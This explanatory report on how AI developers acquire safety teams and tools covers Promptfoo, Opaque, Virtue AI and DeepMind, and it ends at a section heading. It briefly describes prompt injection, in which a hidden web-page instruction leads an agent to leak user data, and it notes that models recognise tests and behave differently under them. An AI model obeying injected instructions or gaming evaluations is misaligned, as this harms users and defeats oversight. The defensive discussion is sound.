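# How AI developers acquire safety research talent and methods through acquisitions and hiring

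## What safety capability consists of and how a developer can obtain it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have to find out how their models might cause harm and make that harm less likely, both before release and while people use the models. Safety capability consists of the people, tools, methods and working routines that let them do this. A developer can obtain it by buying a start-up that has such people, hiring them away as a team or one at a time, building a team with its own staff and budget, or paying outsiders to do the work.

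Much of what a developer obtains through acquisitions and hiring is unfinished research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) points out that developers have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A developer is therefore often paying for people who are still working on this problem and for whatever they have built so far.

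### The kinds of safety work

Alignment is work on making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In one common technique, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains it towards the ones they preferred. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whose intentions should count, which could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

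Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. A researcher might record a model's internal activity while it gives true answers and again while it gives false ones as instructed, look for differences, and then alter the activity that differs to see whether the answer changes.

Evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for instance by giving it fifty hacking exercises in a closed environment and counting how many it solves. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. A red team might spend a week trying to persuade the same model to help with a real break-in, which its developer trained it to refuse.

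AI security protects AI systems and their users against attack, data leaks and misuse. A typical problem is prompt injection. For example, someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page while booking a flight obeys it and sends off the user's data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, includes defences against prompt injection among its research priorities.

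Alignment and AI security are different fields, though they can look like one to outsiders. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates safety from security by intent and puts alignment under safety. It gives the example of Alice sending a message to Bob. If noise on the line garbles the message, a checksum (a short number computed from the message) will reveal the damage. If an intruder alters the message deliberately, the intruder can recompute the checksum too, so Alice needs cryptography with a secret key. Skill with checksums gives little help with cryptography, or the reverse.

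A security specialist starts from an asset, an adversary who wants it and a vulnerability the adversary could use. An alignment failure needs no adversary, because training may have produced a model with a goal slightly different from the intended one. The harm then comes from the system the security specialist is trying to protect. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) similarly argues that threat modelling, the security profession's standard way of listing possible attacks, serves to protect a system from its environment and is poorly suited to measuring harms from the system itself. Alignment has also become a specialised problem. Pistillo and colleagues recently reported that standard alignment evaluations could not tell ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, a failure that a security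 measure such as a better filter for hidden instructions in web pages would not have prevented.

AI security and alignment do overlap. Lin and colleagues note that a model which trusts its inputs too readily has an alignment flaw that attackers can exploit through prompt injection. A misaligned agent running inside a company also resembles a disloyal employee, a problem security staff know well. And the case for treating the fields as separate rests mostly on definitions and analogies, without comparing how security and alignment specialists perform on each other's tasks. Still, the case is strong enough that a developer that takes on an excellent AI security team can count on gaining red teaming skill and probably some evaluation skill, but can't assume it has gained alignment skill without looking at who is in the team.

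### What can change hands

When capability moves from one organisation to another, up to four things move: people, code and data, published methods, and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people have not written down.

Code and data are the easiest parts of safety capability to acquire. A developer can buy or license a test suite, a classifier that screens prompts or an archive of past attacks, and the contract can specify each file. This matters more than it used to, because software now does a large share of daily safety work. By Pistillo and colleagues' reading of Anthropic's disclosures, the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and human staff review about 50 of them. But safety software becomes outdated quickly, because attackers adapt and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. An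 acquired test suite therefore loses value unless someone keeps revising it.

Published methods usually need no contract. Anyone can read the paper, and unless a patent stands in the way a developer can try a rival's technique the week it appears. How far the paper will take it is less clear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built a system that tries to write working code from machine-learning papers, and they sorted the missing details by how hard they are to recover, using three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins:

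- Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they assume the reader knows earlier work. The system looks for it in the code of the papers that the target paper cites.
- Somatic knowledge is a practitioner's feel for the work, such as how to keep a calculation numerically stable. The system approximates it by running its draft, reading the error messages and logs, and repairing the code.
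- Collective knowledge consists of habits a whole research community shares, such as training tricks. The system infers these from clusters of papers with similar implementations.

On 40 test papers, the results fell short of the official code by 10.04% on average. This fairly small gap counts against the view that a method is worthless without its inventors. But these were general machine-learning papers with official code to compare against. The experiment also counted a detail as tacit only if code, logs and related papers eventually revealed it, so it did not measure know-how that leaves no trace in any of these. A safety team may also have no published score to aim at, and a copied defence can look correct until somebody attacks it properly.

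Some of the knowledge that is never recorded is quite ordinary. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing inside organisations, mentions the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures, team conventions and informal rules of thumb. A red team might know which attacks are a waste of time against a certain type of model, or which alarming test result is nearly always caused by a bug in the test. People often do not pass this knowledge on, even to colleagues, because they are busy or do not know who would benefit.

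A contract can do little to secure the transfer of tacit knowledge. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) treats this knowledge as belonging to the person who has it, says that others acquire it by doing the work alongside someone more experienced, and describes contracts over its transfer as "inherently incomplete". A buyer can require a departing founder to give ten training sessions, but neither side can list beforehand everything the sessions should cover, and it is hard to prove afterwards that something was left out.

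Tacit knowledge moves with the people who hold it, and they move only if they agree to. A purchase may carry employment contracts over to the new owner, but each employee can still resign. This makes hiring an important channel for knowledge, and large employers have been gaining from it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced job changes in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia and found that the top tenth of receiving firms took 73.0% of AI hires in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. The group of most central firms changed more from year to year than it did for other kinds of work, so the lead was not secure. The data end in 2022 and do not separate safety jobs, a small part of the total, from other AI jobs. They also track only job changes, and the paper's claim that knowledge moves with workers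 comes from earlier research on engineers.

### Why the receiving firm matters

Even if the people join and bring everything they know, the developer may be unable to use it. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), who gave this ability its standard name in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cite, among other evidence, a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did.

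A firm's absorptive capacity depends not only on what each employee can absorb, but also on who talks to whom and whether the listeners have enough background to follow. A single eminent interpretability researcher can explain new findings to engineers who have never studied a model's internals, but the engineers need some grounding of their own before they can act on them.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can buy this ability, whether by hiring, paying consultants or acquiring companies, only to a limited extent when the new knowledge has to fit with the firm's other activities. Some of what newcomers need to know is specific to the firm, including its procedures, its particular needs and who knows what. Much of this is tacit, and they can learn it only by working there. The article cites earlier findings of considerable delays before new technical staff are integrated. The developer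 and the newcomers therefore each have to learn tacit knowledge from the other.

By the same reasoning, Cohen and Levinthal warn that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to judge which new results matter. It then sees no reason to start again, and starting again costs more each year. They call this lockout. For example, a developer that closes its interpretability team may later be unable to tell whether an interpretability start-up is worth buying.

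The 1990 theory of absorptive capacity in industrial research suggests that frontier developers should absorb alignment research more easily than a bank would, because they already employ many people who understand how models learn, and alignment work draws on that understanding. However, absorptive capacity is specific to a field, and expertise in making models more capable is not enough for a manager to judge whether a safety test is any good.

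### The five routes

An acquisition is the purchase of a company with its staff contracts, code and customers. It is called an acqui-hire if the buyer mainly wants to employ the staff, in which case the buyer often closes the product afterwards. In a team hire, also called a reverse acqui-hire, the developer recruits a start-up's founders and staff without buying the company, and sometimes also licenses its technology. Individual hiring brings in researchers one by one. In an internal build, the developer creates a safety team or method with its own staff and budget. Under an outside contract, another organisation supplies a test, a tool or an assessment.

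| Route | What the developer gets | What stays behind | Who consents | How fast it works | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition or acqui-hire | The company, with its code, data, customers and staff contracts | Anyone who leaves, and what they know | The owners, sometimes a competition authority, and in effect every employee who stays | Slow to close; the team can then start work together | Resale or closure, usually without the people who have left |
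| Team hire | Founders and selected staff who already work well together; perhaps a licence | The company, its customers, unlicensed code and the remaining staff | Each recruit; the start-up too if it grants a licence | Fast once the recruits sign | Resignations or dismissals; a licence may run out |
| Individual hiring | One person's skill and judgement | Former colleagues, and the old employer's code and data | The researcher | A notice period, then time to learn the firm | Resignation or dismissal |
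| Internal build | A team that knows the developer's own models and routines | Know-how that exists only in other organisations | The developer's management and the staff who join | Slowest, since people must learn or develop the methods | A budget cut or a transfer of staff |
| Outside contract | A result, a tool or some months of expert attention | The contractor's staff and most of their know-how | Both organisations | Fast once they agree on access | Expiry or termination |

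Real deals mix these. A team hire with a broad licence is close to an acquisition. An embedded assessor is an outside researcher who works inside a developer under contract while remaining employed elsewhere. The assessor learns the firm's routines almost as a new employee would, but leaves with that knowledge when the contract ends. The last column also does not show that a manager can dissolve a safety team in an afternoon, while putting another together may, by the logic of lockout, take years.

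### Four outcomes

A developer that obtains safety capability may keep it as a working unit, spread it through the firm, move it into product work, or lose it. Outsiders rarely see inside these companies, so they have to infer the outcome from indirect signs.

If the unit persists, the same named people keep publishing together under the developer's name or keep being identified as the group responsible for a certain kind of test. If they stop appearing in public work, it is harder to tell whether the unit still exists, because the team may be working as hard as before on things its employer prefers to keep private.

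The best place to see whether an outside method has spread within a developer is the safety report published with a new model, often called a system card. If the report cites the method and staff beyond the original team ran it, the method has spread. Its appearance in the reports for two or three consecutive models is stronger evidence than its appearance in one. Even then, a citation shows only that the method was used, not whether the result changed any decision about release.

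When a developer moves safety researchers to product work, the change is easy to mistake for success because they may all still be employed. The signs are that a research tool becomes a feature for paying customers, job titles change, and papers on the original question stop. This isn't necessarily bad for the public, since a prompt injection defence in a product protects its users. More is lost when the researchers worked on alignment, because a customer feature seldom answers the question they were studying.

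The clearest signs are those that a developer has lost a safety capability. Staff profiles list other employers, the code repository has had no changes for a year, and later safety reports no longer mention the method. Any one of these alone is weak evidence, because a team may have dropped a tool after finding a better one. A tool can also remain in a repository without anyone running it. Many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so evidence that a developer uses a method should count for more than evidence that it has one.

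## Buying a safety company outright

When a developer buys a start-up, much of the negotiation is about how to keep the staff, since any of them can resign.

### From first approach to integration

Often the buyer already knows the start-up as a customer or partner. When OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement to buy neptune.ai, whose software lets researchers follow a model's training as it happens, it said the two companies had been developing tools together. Anthropic (2026) bought Stainless after relying on it for years to generate all its official software development kits, the code libraries that programmers use to connect to its models. A buyer with this history knows whether the product works and which engineers are good, things an outsider could hardly learn in a few weeks of talks.

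The two sides then agree on a price, usually starting from the start-up's valuation in its last funding round. Investors tend to hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If investors put $20 million into a start-up that sells for $25 million, the founders and employees may have only $5 million to share. A buyer that mainly wants the staff will probably offer them a separate compensation package.

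The parties commit to a deal when they sign it, but ownership passes only at closing, once they have met conditions such as shareholder consent or clearance from a competition authority. Deals can fail before closing. *Staying the Course* (aicentral, 2026) reports that OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of the coding start-up Windsurf did so in July 2025. Rivals can also react before closing. While OpenAI's planned purchase of Ona, which sells cloud environments for AI agents, was still pending, Ona told its customers that Anthropic was about to end Ona's access to its models and had linked the decision to the purchase.

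Start-up employees usually earn their shares over time, or "vest". A common schedule runs for four years and gives nothing to anyone who leaves in the first year. If an engineer on this schedule has worked there for two years when the company is bought, the buyer pays for the half of her shares that she has earned. It typically converts the other half into its own shares or cash, due in instalments over the next two years. The buyer may also ask the founders to put part of what they have already earned on a new schedule. These terms make leaving expensive until the last instalment is paid, and much less so afterwards. Acquired staff leave at higher rates than ordinary recruits, according to studies of start-up acquisitions.

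After an acquisition closes, the buyer decides what happens to the start-up's customers, who can quickly lose access to its product. Vercept, a Seattle start-up that Anthropic bought in February 2026, gave users of its desktop application 30 days' notice that it would be shut down, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*.

Open-source code is harder for a new owner to take away. The MIT licence, for instance, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell a program, and in practice the owner can't take back versions that are already public. The owner can still stop working on the program or publish later versions on stricter terms. Users may then continue from the last open-source version, which programmers call forking, if they find people to maintain it.

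### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo began as a side project of Ian Webster, an engineer leading a team at the chat platform Discord that built products on large language models. He found that ordinary security scanners did not address prompt injection, so he wrote his own tool on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The code repository dates from April 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source packages. Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around the tool in 2024.

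A user of the tool writes a configuration file listing the prompts to send, the models to test and the rules each answer has to pass. The software then runs the tests automatically and checks the results against the rules, according to Techzine. A bank, for example, could put 300 questions to its customer chatbot and require that no answer contain another customer's account number. It could repeat the test whenever it changed the chatbot's instructions or model, and hold back the update if anything failed. For red teaming, the tool sends hostile inputs, such as attempts to make the chatbot leak data or misuse software it controls.

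This is mostly AI security and evaluation work, and it concerns finished applications more than the underlying models. Promptfoo might well show that the bank's chatbot obeys an instruction hidden in an email, but it would be much less likely to show that the model had learned a goal its developer never intended.

By the time of the sale, more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo, 130,000 of them were active each month, and its users included teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, according to Webster and D'Angelo in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. The company had only 23 staff, some of them in sales and operations. Techzine puts its total funding at $23.6 million, including $18.4 million from a July 2025 round that reportedly valued the company at about $86 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) noted that the parties did not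 disclose the sale price.

OpenAI (2026) announced the agreement on 9 March 2026. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, a platform it had launched about a month earlier, on which companies create and run AI agents. Customers would be able to test their agents for prompt injection, data leaks and tool misuse during development, and keep records of the results for compliance. The OpenAI executive quoted in the announcement was the chief technology officer for business applications. Webster and D'Angelo wrote more ambitiously of work "within the model and infrastructure layers", but OpenAI's plan was for a business product and did not commit the company to using Promptfoo on its own models before release.

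OpenAI gave no closing date. The closest substitute is a notice dated 16 March 2026 on the front page of Promptfoo's code repository, in which Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI. Aicentral places the deal in early April. If either date is right, the deal closed within about a month of the announcement.

Work on the open-source tool continued after that. D'Angelo edited the notice about joining OpenAI, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a new version on 28 May and further changes to the code on 7 June. The tool was still under the MIT licence, and its description still named Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek alongside OpenAI's GPT models. Three months is early to judge whether the staff will stay, however, because few of them would have had a financial reason to leave yet if they have ordinary vesting schedules.

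There is better evidence that OpenAI meant to use what it had bought. On 3 June, OpenAI (2026) told customers that it was winding down Evals, its own product for testing model outputs, and recommended that they move to Promptfoo. It could easily have kept Evals and dropped the competing tool it had acquired. Customers who move have to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warned them that some scores may change and that they should check any grader they recreate, especially one that uses a model as the judge, before relying on it.

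### The objection that the tool is no longer neutral

Many companies run the same Promptfoo tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and some presumably use the results to choose a supplier. Now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, it could adjust the default tests to suit its own models or let support for other companies' models fall behind. It might also learn where its rivals' models fail.

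The tool could lose customers even if OpenAI did none of this. Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* argues that the software still works with all the main providers and that the risk is in purchasing decisions. Security and procurement teams at companies that use models from several suppliers now have a reason to prefer a vendor that none of those suppliers owns. Sacra names Protect AI, SPLX and Noma Security as alternatives.

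OpenAI promised to continue building the open-source project. The founders also promised continued support for "a diverse range of providers and models", since real teams use more than one. OpenAI did not make that promise in its announcement.

Open code is a good defence against rigged tests because anyone can read it, and a rival that found a bias towards GPT in the default settings would have every reason to publicise it. According to Promptfoo, evaluations also run on the user's own machine, which limits what OpenAI could learn from them, though prompts sent to a hosted model still reach that model's provider. Openness does less to prevent neglect. If the team prioritises Frontier, the code that connects Promptfoo to Claude or Gemini could go out of date even if nobody at OpenAI intends it to. Outsiders also can't inspect the parts that OpenAI builds inside Frontier as they can the public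 repository.

A competitor can also cut off an acquired tool's access to its models, as happened to Ona, even if the new owner does nothing. Promptfoo is less exposed because its users connect to each model with their own access keys, whereas Ona supplied Anthropic's models to customers itself. As of June, Promptfoo's project description still listed Anthropic as a user, although that line may not have been checked since the sale.

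So the fear that OpenAI would drop rival models had not come true by June 2026. Sacra's prediction about trust is harder to assess, because the evidence would have to come from what customers buy, which activity in a code repository doesn't show. A company that uses Promptfoo results to choose between OpenAI and its competitors would be sensible to repeat the important tests with a second tool.

### Anthropic's purchase of Opaque Systems

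In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, a company that specialises in confidential computing and grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever runs the computer may then be able to read it. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the data only inside a sealed region of memory that the operator's software cannot read. Before sending any data, the customer checks a signed statement from the processor to confirm that the expected program is running there, a step known as attestation. A hospital could use this to have a model analyse patient records on rented servers without showing the records to the cloud company.

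Opaque later applied the same idea to AI agents. It aimed to provide "cryptographic evidence of what ran, where it ran, and under which policies", according to a statement quoted in Dumitrescu's *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic*. In June 2026 it launched an open framework for verifying agents' identity, governance and actions, as Converge Digest reported in *OPAQUE Launches Open Framework for Verifiable AI Agents and Secure MCP* (2026).

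Anthropic did not disclose the price. In February, OPAQUE (2026) had announced a funding round that valued it at about $300 million, more than three times Promptfoo's reported valuation. The announcement already listed Anthropic among the companies that had adopted or endorsed confidential AI. Opaque's customers fare worse than Promptfoo's, since the company is not staying in business. Its team is joining Anthropic and it is moving to close its business, though its open-source work continues, according to 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*.

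Some of Opaque's best-known founders may not join Anthropic. StartupCafe's *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica* lists five founders. One of them, the cryptographer Raluca Ada Popa, now heads Gemini security at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of Anthropic. According to StartupCafe's reading of her LinkedIn profile, she stopped being Opaque's president in December 2024, although Dumitrescu still gives her that title. Another, Ion Stoica, teaches at Berkeley and has co-founded several other companies. Anthropic is probably getting the engineers who put the research into practice, and they may be what it wanted.

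Opaque is a mixed case as a safety purchase, and the deal offers very little directly to alignment research. Attestation can prove which program ran, but not that the program's goals are the intended ones. A misaligned model running inside a sealed region would still produce valid evidence that it had run there.

It offers more for security and oversight. The same hardware can make it harder to steal a model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. After an incident, investigators could use a signed record of an agent's actions, since the agent could not easily falsify it. In principle, an outside assessor could also confirm that a developer deployed the same model it tested. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as better security for agents' workflows, which fits this reading.

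Opaque's engineers could also help Anthropic with a commercial problem, which is finding misuse in customer data that it is not allowed to read. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would keep all customer data from its most powerful models for 30 days so that it could look for new kinds of cyberattack, and customers complained. In November it introduced a system that lets business customers store the data themselves and hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans it for signs of attack. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) reports that Anthropic had been developing this system since at least August, so the purchase of Opaque does not explain it.

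Under the new system, Anthropic receives an alert when the scan finds something, but the privacy protections prevent it from opening the transcripts to see what happened, and the customer decides how to respond. This works poorly if the customer is the attacker. Confidential computing will therefore help safety only if the automatic checks inside it are good, because a person may not be able to look at the transcripts afterwards.

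### Sellers that went to other buyers

Many companies besides frontier developers also buy firms that test and protect AI systems, including some firms that had worked closely with frontier developers. Haize Labs, founded in 2024, did red teaming and safeguards work with frontier developers and sold testing and monitoring tools to large companies. On 17 September 2026, Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, announced that it had bought Haize Labs. *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* (Dina, 2026) reports that the team will become Beacon's applied AI research group. Haize Labs' chief executive, Leonard Tang, will lead the AI system that Beacon installs across its 45 software companies, whose customers include campgrounds and construction firms.

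Tang explained the choice by arguing that large corporations will have plenty of AI, and that the harder problem is making it useful to the businesses where most people work. The frontier developers that had used Haize Labs keep whatever reports and code they paid for, but because of the sale, a group of people who had learned how their models fail now works mainly on something else. The developers may find it harder to get the same people back for the next model.

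Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, bought Chatterbox Labs, a firm founded in 2011 that tests AI models and makes guardrails (software that blocks unwanted inputs and outputs). According to Phoronix's *Red Hat Acquires Another AI Company*, Red Hat plans to release the firm's proprietary technology as open source over time, as it has done with earlier acquisitions. If it does, frontier developers will be able to use the code for free, but they won't gain the people who wrote it.

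Cisco, the network equipment maker, announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, whose products tested AI models for weaknesses and filtered their inputs and outputs. In January 2025, Cisco launched AI Defense, a security product that drew on Robust Intelligence's technology.

Anaconda, a distributor of software packages for data scientists, acquired Enkrypt AI, which finds and reduces security risks in models and agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* reports that Enkrypt AI's products, plans and customer support will continue unchanged, and that Anaconda describes the technology as vendor-neutral.

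Companies like these have good reason to prefer a buyer that does not train frontier models. Enkrypt AI already worked with OpenAI's business product and planned similar support for Anthropic's. Under Anaconda, it can support both without customers wondering which one it favours. A sale to either developer would have raised the same doubts that Promptfoo now faces.

### How small the safety share is

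OpenAI buys far more companies than Anthropic. By aicentral's count, OpenAI had closed only three acquisitions before its pace picked up in April 2025. It closed eight in 2025 and seven more by mid-April 2026. Anthropic closed two in 2025 and one more, Vercept, by mid-April 2026. Anthropic has since added at least Stainless in May and Opaque in October, while OpenAI has at least agreed to buy Ona.

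Promptfoo is the only one of OpenAI's seven deals from early 2026 that mainly concerns testing or securing AI. The others include a medical records app, an editor for scientific documents, a maker of Python programming tools and a personal finance start-up. Aicentral's count of seven is generous because it includes OpenClaw, an open-source agent project. OpenAI hired its creator, but he said the project itself would move to an independent foundation, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

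The difference in price is probably even larger. OpenAI paid more than $6 billion for io, a hardware start-up, and $1.1 billion for Statsig, whose software helps companies test new product features. Promptfoo's reported valuation was $86 million, less than 1.5 per cent of the io price, so OpenAI could have paid several times the valuation and still spent comparatively little.

One of Anthropic's three known purchases in 2026 is related to safety. That is a higher proportion, but with so few deals, a single one changes it a lot. OpenAI's purchase of Neptune is a borderline case. Neptune's software shows how a model changes during training, which could help safety researchers, but OpenAI presented the purchase as support for its frontier model research in general.

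The two clear cases, Promptfoo and Opaque, are both AI security companies, and neither brought its buyer an established alignment or interpretability team. The counts therefore suggest that developers got most of their alignment researchers in other ways. They don't measure a developer's overall spending on safety, since a company could buy no start-ups and still employ hundreds of safety researchers.

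### Safety terms in a contract of sale

A seller can negotiate commitments from the buyer as well as a price. The best-known case is DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. According to later press accounts, Google promised the founders that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology and would not use the technology for military or surveillance purposes.

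Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it supervised anything. DeepMind's leaders then sought independence by negotiating with Google for several years over a separate legal structure. One idea was a form that non-profit organisations use, on the grounds that a single company should not control very powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks. By then DeepMind relied on Google for money and computing power, so it probably had little leverage.

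In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, so the acquired company's leadership gained influence. But the new unit also became responsible for Gemini, the family of models behind many of Google's products, and DeepMind's research could no longer realistically be kept separate from Google's business.

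The promise about military use also weakened. *Time* reported in 2024 that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees had signed a letter urging the company to drop its contracts with military organisations. In February 2025, Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Terms like these are difficult to enforce once a sale has closed. The buyer controls the company that would have to complain, and the founders who negotiated the terms now work for the buyer. A court would also struggle to calculate damages for an ethics board that does nothing. The public, which such a board is supposed to protect, is not a party to the contract and usually can't read it.

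A stronger term would give rights to someone the buyer does not control. For example, the seller could insist on an independent trustee with a veto over certain uses, or on a licence that lets a university keep using the safety tools. Promptfoo's users already have a modest protection of this kind, because they can keep and change the code they have, whatever OpenAI later does with the project.

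## Hiring a start-up's team without buying the company

In a team hire, the founders and the staff the developer picks resign from the start-up and join the developer as employees, usually at the same time. The start-up keeps its code, data, patents and customer contracts, and the recruits can't lawfully take confidential material with them.

### Licences, investors and the people left behind

Many of these deals therefore include a licence. A non-exclusive licence lets the developer use the start-up's technology while the start-up can still license it to others. The fee also gives the start-up money to pay its investors. Suppose they put in $20 million and the developer pays $30 million for a licence. The start-up can return the $20 million with a modest profit and keep a few million to run on. Investors who get their money back are less likely to sue the founders for leaving.

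*What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) dates the trend towards such deals to 2024. That March, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot company, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for a licence.

Meta made a similar deal in March 2026 with Dreamer, a start-up that helps people create their own AI agents. The founders and team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most advanced models. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reported that Dreamer's backers would get their money back. A brief market report, *Meta Hires Ex-Google Hugo Barra and Stripe’s David Singleton for AI Agents*, adds that they will receive more than they invested, that Meta took a non-exclusive licence, and that Dreamer remains a separate legal entity.

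The start-up left behind may be only a shell, with some patents and a bank account but no working product. In other cases it carries on as a smaller firm under new managers, as Inflection did.

The employees the developer does not hire usually do worst. They hold shares or options in a company that has just lost its founders. In an ordinary acquisition they would have some claim on the price, although investors with preferred shares would still come first. When OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and reportedly agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees and compensation. The deal left out most of the staff. Luckily for them, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf a few days later and promised that every remaining employee would share in the proceeds.

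Siegel Singh argues that people thinking of joining a start-up now have to judge whether its founders might leave without them, and that some will choose a safer job at a large firm instead. She also says that team hires could deprive venture capital funds of the very large returns they depend on. This conflicts slightly with her point that investors are among the first to benefit, though both can be true if investors recover their money with a small profit but lose the chance of a huge one. She gives no figures on how many engineers or investors have been put off.

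### Why merger rules often miss these deals

In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities before they close a large purchase of voting shares or assets, and then usually wait 30 days. The basic threshold in 2026 is about $134 million. An employment contract transfers neither shares nor assets. An exclusive licence can count as the purchase of an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't, which may be one reason licences in team hires are so often non-exclusive. A developer can therefore have a team at work within days, while a purchase of the same company might still be waiting for clearance.

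The authorities can investigate a deal even if nobody had to notify them of it, but by the time they do, there may be little they can reverse. Although a court can order a company to sell a subsidiary, it can't order engineers to return to their old employer.

The US Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation into team hires shortly before Siegel Singh wrote in March 2026. An investigation doesn't change the notification rules, and it evidently didn't deter Meta, which hired another start-up's team three months later.

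European authorities have gone further on whether such deals count as mergers, mainly because of Microsoft's deal with Inflection. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that hiring a team and licensing its technology could together amount to a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic threat to competition. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded that the deal was a merger in principle, but Inflection had done too little business in Germany for German merger control to apply.

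The European Commission took a similar view of the deal but had even less power to act. Inflection's turnover was too small to meet the EU's own thresholds, so seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal. They withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another case that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. A developer therefore can't assume that hiring a team in Europe instead of buying the company will avoid merger control, though none of these authorities stopped Microsoft.

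Avoiding merger review may matter less for safety start-ups than the general debate about team hires implies. Promptfoo's last reported valuation was below the American merger notification threshold, so OpenAI could probably have bought it without notifying regulators. A developer that hires a small red teaming firm's staff instead of buying the firm probably has other reasons, such as wanting only some of the people.

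### The Virtue AI team before Meta

Virtue AI sold tools for testing and protecting AI systems, and had raised $30 million. Three of its founders were well-known academics. Dawn Song, a professor at Berkeley, is the most cited researcher in computer security, according to a ranking quoted in Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. In 2005 she proposed a form of dynamic taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and tracks it through a running program to see whether it reaches anything dangerous. Bo Li had won several major prizes for young researchers. Song, Li and the third academic, Sanmi Koyejo, had already worked together on *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for leaks of private data, bias and vulnerability to hostile prompts, among other problems.

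The company made tools for use before and after an AI system's launch. VirtueRed ran automated attacks on a customer's model, and Enterprise Security Tech reports that these attacks tested more than 320 "attack surfaces and risk dimensions", including data leaks and prompt injection. VirtueGuard screened text, images, video, audio and code while the system was running. VirtueAgent Suite sat between an AI agent and its tools and checked each action against the customer's rules.

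The security system has to follow an agent's whole sequence of actions, because checking each action separately is not always enough. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese technology site's account of the deal from the team's side, explains that an agent might read a file, write some code and change a setting, each for a sensible reason, and still leak data through the combination.

The work was mostly AI security. Li told Leiphone that security and alignment have become hard to separate now that agents act on people's behalf. But the tools mainly enforced rules customers had already written, and did little to explain why a model tried to break them.

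Virtue AI's customers included large companies, and banks and insurers were among the most eager because regulators watch them closely. The company had also worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026).

Meta was also a customer of Virtue AI. According to Leiphone, the relationship began as a strategic partnership, and Virtue AI first had to show Meta, which had its own security teams, that an outside supplier was worth having. After using the tools for some time, Meta became interested in the people who made them. It was developing personal agents to carry out tasks for users and wanted help making them safe.

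The team worried that accepting might limit their freedom to do research or split up the group. They were also concerned about their existing customers and whether their product would survive the move. They didn't know whether they could change Meta's main systems or would end up doing peripheral work. Other companies had shown interest, but the team thought Meta's plans fitted their experience best.

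### From the hire to the split

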